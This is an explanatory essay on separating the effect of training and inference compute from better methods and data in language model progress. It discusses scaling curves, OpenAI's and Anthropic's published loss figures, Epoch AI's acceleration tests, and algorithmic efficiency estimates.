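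Training data is a large part of why compute alone doesn't determine a language model's scores. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different text get different scores, and that even models with equal loss can score differently. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining loss tracks ability closely as long as the training text stays the same, even if model size and design change. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability within one family of models, but a much poorer one for comparing models from companies that train on different text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that further training after pretraining can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

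### Better scores at equal compute

Models with the same training compute often score differently, so compute does not fully explain performance. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 performs near chance and a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM does better, despite using slightly less compute. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training on more code and more languages, and from a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, because retraining such large models would cost too much.

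A change in how a model works through a problem can also lower the training compute it needs. GPT-3 began to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples at 3.1×10^23 FLOP. Nye and colleagues trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions, and this began to help at 8.9×10^19 FLOP, about 3,500 times less. The difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because the LaMDA models had extra training on addition and GPT-3 did not. The comparison does show that the compute threshold depends on the method and data as well as the task.

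GPT-3's results include a similar example. On a test in which models supply the last word of a passage, a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record-holder, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. The record came partly from the prompt, in which Brown and colleagues gave the model several solved fill-in-the-blank examples so that it could infer that the answer should be a single word.

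The equal-compute comparison that spans the most time is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI compared this gap with how MMLU scores vary with pretraining compute among OpenAI's models that do not reason before answering, and concluded that the compute needed for a given score had fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to an efficiency gain of 32-fold to about 3,000-fold.

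The range is wide and could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI estimated the effect of compute from models released in different years, so its slope is probably too steep, as with historical chess records, and the estimated efficiency gain too small. On the other hand, OpenAI may have used larger models to prepare gpt-oss-20b's training material, and the comparison leaves out those models' compute. Companies also optimize their models for well-known tests, which can raise MMLU scores more than it raises general ability. Finally, gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, so it may use more inference compute per question than GPT-3 did.

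MMLU cannot answer this question for newer models because it leaves them little room to improve. In a separate comparison of GPT generations, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93% on it. Most tests on which GPT-3 did reasonably well have the same problem, so none of them can be used alone to track progress from 2020 to the present.

### Which jumps disappear?

The answer depends on which change in performance one has in mind:

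| Change in performance | Plotted against training compute | With a smoother score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's lower pretraining loss | no clear jump | already smooth |
| GPT-3's ability to do multi-digit arithmetic | jump remains | jump mostly disappears |
| The start of improvement on MMLU | jump remains | jump remains in Du and colleagues' tests |
| PaLM's lead over GPT-3 on 14 tasks | gap remains | not tested |
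| gpt-oss-20b's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU | gap remains | not tested |

The case for compute is strongest in the first row. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI changed little except the amount of compute and text, and the loss fell about as much as the existing curve implied. The case is weaker for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish its training compute, so outsiders cannot place it on the same chart. But the successful HumanEval forecast suggests that GPT-4 followed a curve that OpenAI could measure in advance.

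The scoring method explains the arithmetic results, but it cannot fully explain the MMLU result. More compute clearly helped produce both abilities, although Gwern is right that nobody could have predicted them from the loss curve.

The last two rows are evidence that better methods and data mattered, but not that the improvements came suddenly. Five years of steady improvement by a factor of 2 to 5 a year would put gpt-oss-20b far above GPT-3 without a breakthrough in any single year.

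## Did more compute cause the accelerations since 2024?

Since 2024, AI companies have added two large uses of compute that pretraining figures leave out. They train models further with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they let the finished models write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, followed by o1 in December and o3 in April 2025. Scores on many tests began to rise faster around then. A second acceleration came in 2026, in OpenAI's pretraining loss and in Anthropic's overall capability scores. Extra compute very likely contributed to the first acceleration and may have contributed to the second. The companies have not published the figures needed to work out how much of either acceleration would remain after adjusting for compute.

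### Compute that pretraining figures miss

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions or programming tasks with tests, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way tend to try several approaches and check their work, which takes far more tokens than answering directly.

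By a standard rule of thumb, a transformer uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates and about six for each token it is trained on. Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6×10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning then used ten million attempts at practice problems, each 20,000 tokens long, generating the attempts would take 4×10^22 FLOP and training on them another 1.2×10^23. The total is less than 3% of the pretraining compute. If the developers later did 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it would take more than twice as much compute as pretraining.

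Inference compute grows too. The same model would use about 10^14 FLOP to answer directly in 500 tokens, and 40 times as much to give a reasoned answer of 20,000 tokens. Running 100 attempts and choosing the most common answer would multiply inference compute by another 100. The pretraining figure is 6×10^24 FLOP in every case.

OpenAI's o3 showed how much scores can depend on this spending. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at a setting that kept within its cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without this kind of reasoning, had scored about 5%. A raw series would record the 87.5% without adjusting for the extra compute.

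The extra compute halved o3's error rate, but o3 already had most of its lead over GPT-4o at the lower-compute setting. The lead at that setting did not necessarily come from better methods, because o3 still reasoned at length and made several attempts at each puzzle, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the test's public puzzles. The published scores do not include a comparison at equal compute, in which GPT-4o would get as many tokens as o3.

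### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's loss figures allow a different comparison, between models with roughly the same pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these scores come from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The two models are slightly closer together on Epoch AI's original ECI.

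| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without long reasoning, predicts text better than o3 but scores 10 to 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. 机器之心 lists Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet at the same loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

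The gap of roughly 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 came from more reinforcement learning compute, more inference compute, and better methods for using both, with almost no contribution from better pretraining. Models with equal loss can differ in total compute, so plotting these models against pretraining compute alone would wrongly make the whole gap look like the result of better methods.

### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

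Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had really sped up, using four measures:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several math benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems.

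A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion of the time horizon data, points out that a line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI dealt with this problem by testing predictions instead of fit. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measured how well each predicted the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test.

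On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the major companies' main releases. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for a sharp break.

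When Epoch AI fitted a single break instead, it found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 and METR's time horizon 40% faster since October 2024. Other estimates of the time horizon's acceleration are higher. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, which means the time horizon grew about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

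If the April 2024 date is right, reasoning models cannot be the whole cause, because o1-preview came out five months later. The early scores also suggest a more gradual start. Epoch AI gives o1-preview 135.2, only about one point more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released a month later without long reasoning. The large increase came with o1, which scored 142.3. A participant in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software for its time. On that reading, the acceleration began with the new training, and long reasoning came later.

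WeirdML V2 was the exception, showing no sign of a speed-up. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to detect a speed-up.

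WeirdML limits attempts and tools but does not fix how much a model reasons before each attempt, so it is not a compute-adjusted test. Its lack of acceleration could mean that the other measures accelerated because models used more compute, but it fits just as well with progress having sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies trained for. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of math and programming, where computers can check answers easily.

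The agreement between those measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon might come from a shared measurement artifact, because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

### Does the 2024 break survive adjustment?

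Epoch AI fitted all these trends against release dates, so they show that progress accelerated but not how much of the acceleration compute explains. The ECI also records models at generous settings, with entries such as "o3 (high)", "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)", where the labels give the effort level or the number of reasoning tokens allowed. It is close to a pure raw series, because it records how well the models did but not how much compute they used to answer.

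The answer probably differs for training compute and inference compute. If OpenAI's first reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, as in the invented example, then o1 took only slightly more total training compute than GPT-4o, and adjusting for training compute would leave the acceleration almost unchanged. Adjusting for inference compute would shrink it, perhaps a lot, because o1 writes so much more per question.

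*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* explains the later part of the acceleration by growth in training compute. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the total, so companies could scale it up much faster than pretraining. Once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. The post estimates that this one-time effect would bring the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. In the invented example, the developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold while adding only about a quarter to total training compute, but the next tenfold increase would almost triple the total.

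Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that unsustainable growth in inference compute probably doesn't explain most recent progress. In a comment, a reader suggests checking whether inference costs on METR's tasks double faster than the time horizon does. If both double together, a model that can do a job twice as long also costs twice as much to run, so the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If inference costs double faster, the cost per hour rises, and companies will eventually have to stop extending horizons this way. This check shows whether the trend can continue, but even if it can, much of the growth could still come from more compute.

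Adjusting properly for compute would require four figures for each model: the compute used for pretraining, the compute used for reinforcement learning (including failed attempts), the number of tokens written per question, and the compute per token. It would also require the old method's scaling curve, measured by giving models like GPT-4o more tokens or more attempts. Epoch AI has combined its index with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of compute from that of better software, but the leading AI companies publish too little for anyone to do this with all four figures.

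### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss looks different, because loss measures a model before reinforcement learning or long reasoning can affect it. Pachocki's record covers 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Almost three years after GPT-4, GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on it. Loss then fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 0.732 for a model OpenAI has not released.

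Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Depending on the fit, loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The unreleased model was not used in the fit, so it gives some independent evidence that the decline continued.

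Part of the shape could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects several doubts about it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the record suggests. The years before 2026 would then look too flat, but the tokenizer change could not produce the steep fall afterwards.

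Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code sample in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tested 19 models whose parameters anyone can download, using web text, code and a mixture of other writing, and found similar results for all three. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's own models might differ.

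On the day OpenAI published the figures, Raschka (2026) asked in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI reached that loss with GPT-4.5 mainly by making the model larger, so plotting against compute would help. GPT-4.5, which is a brief dip in a flat series when plotted by date, might then lie on an ordinary scaling curve, and GPT-5.5 might show a gain in efficiency.

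### Why capability scores did not bend with the loss

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a sudden improvement in loss should produce a sudden improvement in test scores. The ECI and METR's own capability index show no such break in early 2026. Two stretches of OpenAI's history show how loosely loss and capability have moved together, using the AECI scores and losses that 机器之心 reports:

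| Period | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI | AECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025) | 0.002 | 22 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.141 | 27 | 17 |

Capability rose faster while loss was flat than while loss was falling. The second period includes ten months before the break, so a short burst of faster progress at the end could have gone undetected, but one close to sevenfold is unlikely.

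On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes good use of long reasoning can score much higher without any change in loss. How much each ability contributes to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time. Both capability indices let models write as much as they need, so they measure the combined result. Faster gains in prediction could then make up for slower gains in reasoning and keep the total rising along a fairly straight line.

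METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its reports. Recalculating the indices with a strict limit on output tokens could test it. If the explanation is right, scores under the limit should rise more slowly than the published scores in 2024 and 2025, and faster in 2026.

Ivanov's results show that gains outside pretraining can be large. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress did not depend on predicting text better. The 6.9-point figure is adjusted for loss, not compute. It includes the effects of better training methods, more reinforcement learning and longer answers, which cannot be separated in Ivanov's data.

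### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. They use a different sample of text, so only the shape of the curve is comparable with OpenAI's. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
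| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November, about twice as fast. METR interprets this as a faster fall in 2026, though less clear than OpenAI's, and adds that part of the contrast may come from how flat OpenAI's loss was before 2026.

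That comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because the released models are dated by their release and the last model had not yet come out. If Anthropic released it a month later, the rate would be about 0.038 a year. With a three-month delay, it would be 0.030, still one and a half times the old rate.

Anthropic's capability scores also began rising faster. According to the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, Anthropic's own fit gave about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the more recent trend is about 29. At OpenAI, loss began improving faster but capability did not, so an explanation for one company's acceleration need not explain the other's.

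### The rival explanations

gw's explanation for OpenAI's loss, delayed scaling followed by a rapid catch-up, rests mostly on timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems and then scale up, perhaps in several overlapping steps.

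The scaling law for loss gives gw some support. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, lowering loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 31 times as much effective compute, and with an exponent half as large, almost 1,000 times as much. Their exponent came from small models trained on web text, so neither number is a good estimate for OpenAI's code. But OpenAI's slow years look strange with either exponent. Loss fell by 0.022 a year, which implies that effective compute grew only 1.6-fold a year with the first exponent and 2.6-fold with the second. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, even before counting efficiency gains. The slow years therefore need explaining as much as the fast months that followed, and gw's account explains both.

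nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), takes up the capability scores and separates them by company. The 2024 break in the ECI was a break for OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's scores did not speed up that year. They did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's models then took over the lead. Each company had one speed-up, and if AI progress had accelerated twice in general, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist asks why the second break should not simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to help from AI coding tools, which were not yet good enough.

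The Claude 3 models fit this only partly. Anthropic gained 10.5 AECI points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet without improvement in loss, so training after pretraining was already adding a great deal by February 2025. But that is about 16 points a year, close to Anthropic's old trend. Reinforcement learning may at first have made up for slow progress in pretraining. Scores would then have accelerated only when both were improving together, which could explain a later break at Anthropic without help from AI.

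The third explanation is help from AI. If coding agents let researchers run more experiments, better methods should arrive faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal evidence. As quoted by dprkay, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. This is the closest published finding to a compute adjustment for 2026, and it counts against a simple hardware explanation. However, readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

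Even if faster growth in compute did not cause the accelerations, something other than AI could have. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a leading factor, and another favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, saying only that it did not involve AI. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year.

METR's statement may also apply only to the slope of the trend, not to a single jump. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above its earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a smaller family released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it. If better methods had caused the whole jump, we would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used a normal amount of training compute for its date, and Opus 4.7 much less than normal.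 In dprkay's own fits, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep matches the data about as well as a doubling of the slope. In that case, a larger model would explain part of the acceleration, and less of it could be attributed to help from AI.

### What a compute-adjusted plot would show

The explanations predict different patterns once compute is on the chart:

| Explanation | Compute used | Performance at equal compute | Afterwards |
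|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed scaling and accumulated research | pretraining compute jumps in 2026 after little growth | one jump, worth about two years of normal gains | return to a normal pace |
| One speed-up per company | reinforcement learning and inference compute surge, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic | similar gains from the same amount of reinforcement learning at both | no further speed-up |
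| Help from AI | grows at its usual pace | improves faster than before | keeps improving faster as AI tools get better |

The first and third explanations are hard to tell apart in the short term because both involve better performance at equal compute. But a store of old research runs out, while help from AI should increase, so another year of data would help more than a better fit to the existing points. The explanations can also be true together. If AI tools helped OpenAI's engineers solve the problems that had delayed larger training runs, the result would appear on the chart as extra compute.

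Neither company has published the training compute needed to draw such a plot. Anthropic has given only an upper limit, saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many used far less and that the statement includes models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress so rapid that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than its loss is.

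The ceiling doesn't show how much compute grew below it. If one model used 10^25 FLOP and its successor used nine times as much, both would be under the limit. The ceiling also covers only single training runs, while Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because companies need so much of it for experiments and for generating training data. The most useful disclosure would be the pretraining compute of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Their losses are already public, so the compute figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would give a rough pre-break scaling curve to compare the other two with.

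## Can the effect of compute be separated from the effect of better methods?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic published all their compute figures, dividing an improvement between compute and better methods would require an assumption about how a new method changes the scaling curve. The usual assumption is that it reduces the compute needed for the same performance by the same factor at every scale, so one number describes the improvement. A method with a threefold compute efficiency gain then does with 10^18 FLOP what the old method did with 3×10^18, and with 10^24 FLOP what the old method did with 3×10^24. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the new curve is the old one shifted sideways.

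A new method can also make the curve steeper. In this invented example, the old method gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the new one gains 15:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 20 | 10 | 0.1-fold |
| 10^18 | 40 | 40 | none |
| 10^20 | 60 | 70 | 10-fold |
| 10^22 | 80 | 100 | 100-fold |

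The lines cross at 10^18 FLOP. A researcher who compared the methods at 10^16 FLOP would reject the new one, but at 10^22 FLOP the old method would need 100 times as much compute to match the new one.

Suppose a company moves from the old method at 10^18 FLOP to the new one at 10^22, so its score rises from 40 to 100. If we add the compute first, compute is worth 40 points and the method 20. If we switch methods first, the switch is worth nothing and compute is worth all 60. In general, the two answers differ by

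(b_new − b_old) × log10(C1/C0)

where b is the number of points each method gains per tenfold increase in compute. Here that is 5 × 4 = 20 points. The company gets those 20 points only by making both changes. When the lines are parallel, the term is zero and the order doesn't matter. The basic formula for the unexplained part of a jump uses the old method's slope, so it always gives these shared points to the method.

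### Experiments with old and new language models

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real methods change the slope. They wanted to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that about a decade of better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient.

They began with ablation experiments, which put older parts back into a modern system to see how much worse it gets. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple operation applied inside each layer, made training 1.17 times as efficient. A newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient, and different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5%. Together,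 the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Even these small gains do not multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Based on the product of the four separately measured gains, the modern version should have been 3.43 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. That is less than the gain measured for the newer encoding of word order alone. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern system than alongside the components it was designed for. If so, multiplying separately measured gains exaggerates progress in methods.

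The scaling experiments gave a very different result. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look directly at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes on the same web text, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The revised figures are 7.9 and 29, respectively.

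They fitted each design's results with the same kind of curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C the training compute, and A a constant for each design. The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the minor improvements since 2017 shifted the curve without changing its slope much.

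The other strongly scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a change in how compute is divided between model size and training text, which involved no new design. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, under which the two grow about equally fast, replaced Kaplan and colleagues' rule. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule is about 1.2 times as efficient as the older one at 10^20 FLOP and about nine times as efficient at 2×10^23 FLOP.

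They extend all the curves to 2×10^23 FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2025, and get a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 846, the newer rule for dividing compute nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. Because the factors multiply, shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent innovations, the transformer and the compute rule, account for 91% of the total. In the revised paper, the total gain up to 2023 is 3,360-fold, and the same two innovations account for 88% of it.

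### How far to trust the extrapolation

Nobody has observed the gains in the thousands, because the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI's main objection to extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude is that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues found that their estimate depends heavily on the slopes. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain up to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every version.

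The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001. A more serious concern is that the LSTMs may have been trained less well than the transformers, because engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. Dropping one standard technique against overfitting lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They cite stochastic gradient descent, an old training algorithm that researchers long thought unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly competitive.

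Other experiments have had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

There is also evidence that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Within each study, the gain grew with compute. The claim that important methods help more at larger scale is therefore much better supported than any particular estimate of the total gain.

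### Why the shares have no single answer

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress depended on using more compute. Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer. A laboratory that adopted every new method but never used more compute would have had less than 1% of the efficiency gain.

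Equally, much of the progress attributed to compute needed a method that could use it. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves give these losses, counted above the floor of 1.9:

| | 10^17 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.14 |
| Transformer | 2.26 | 0.63 |

A million times more compute cuts the LSTM's excess loss by a factor of 2.5 and the transformer's by a factor of 3.6. Excess loss falls from 2.88 for the LSTM with less compute to 0.63 for the transformer with more, and compute's share of that improvement depends on which change we make first. In proportional terms, compute accounts for 61% if we add it first and 84% if we switch to the transformer first. In loss points, the figures are 77% and 72%, so the choice of units changes which order gives compute the larger share.

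Statisticians often average over the possible orders to get the Shapley value. Here the average is 72% in proportional terms and 75% in loss points. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this method and tentatively concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms since 2014. Averaging produces a single number by splitting the shared gain equally, but no experiment can show that an equal split is right.

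The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they don't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient. A high rate of algorithmic progress relative to an old method therefore doesn't show that anybody is still finding better methods.

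Compute also influences which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If hardware had stopped improving in 2012, they would presumably have put more effort into methods that work well on small machines, so rerunning today's methods on 2012 compute budgets would underestimate what researchers could have achieved. Christiano raised the same issue about chess engines designed for big computers. Forethought adds that larger budgets make methods suited to large scale easier to find, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

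These problems affect some comparisons more than others. GPT-3 used nearly the same method as GPT-2, so its lower loss can be attributed fairly clearly to compute and additional text. The modern and retro transformers have almost parallel curves, so a single efficiency gain describes their difference well, at least at the scales tested. AlphaGo is a much harder case, because the older Go programs had no training process to scale up. For a jump that combines a new design with a large increase in compute, the best evidence would be four measurements, with the old and new methods each tested at the smaller and larger compute budgets. An analyst could then separately report the gain that appears only when both changes are made.

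### Data, developers and other hidden causes

The part of a performance jump that compute doesn't explain includes the effects of everything else that changed, not just better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that their figures for algorithmic progress include the effect of improved data quality, which they could not measure separately.

Patel and Han measured a 12-fold efficiency gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer model recipes at 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest dataset was far larger, and its makers had trained a program to select useful text. Because loss depends on the text used, Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests instead.

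The gains from data and from recipes hardly interacted. Their sum accounted for almost 90% of the variation in scores, so the order of the changes made little difference. Both the oldest and newest recipes in the experiment were transformers, so this result does not contradict the importance of the transformer.

The 12-fold figure may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful data selection because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study, run at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. However, that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

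The 3.7-fold figure probably also undervalues the newer recipes. Patel and Han argue that much work on model design was mainly meant to make larger training runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to finish. A fix for these problems may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the old recipe also works. At a scale where the old recipe fails, no amount of compute would let it catch up, so the efficiency gain has no finite value.

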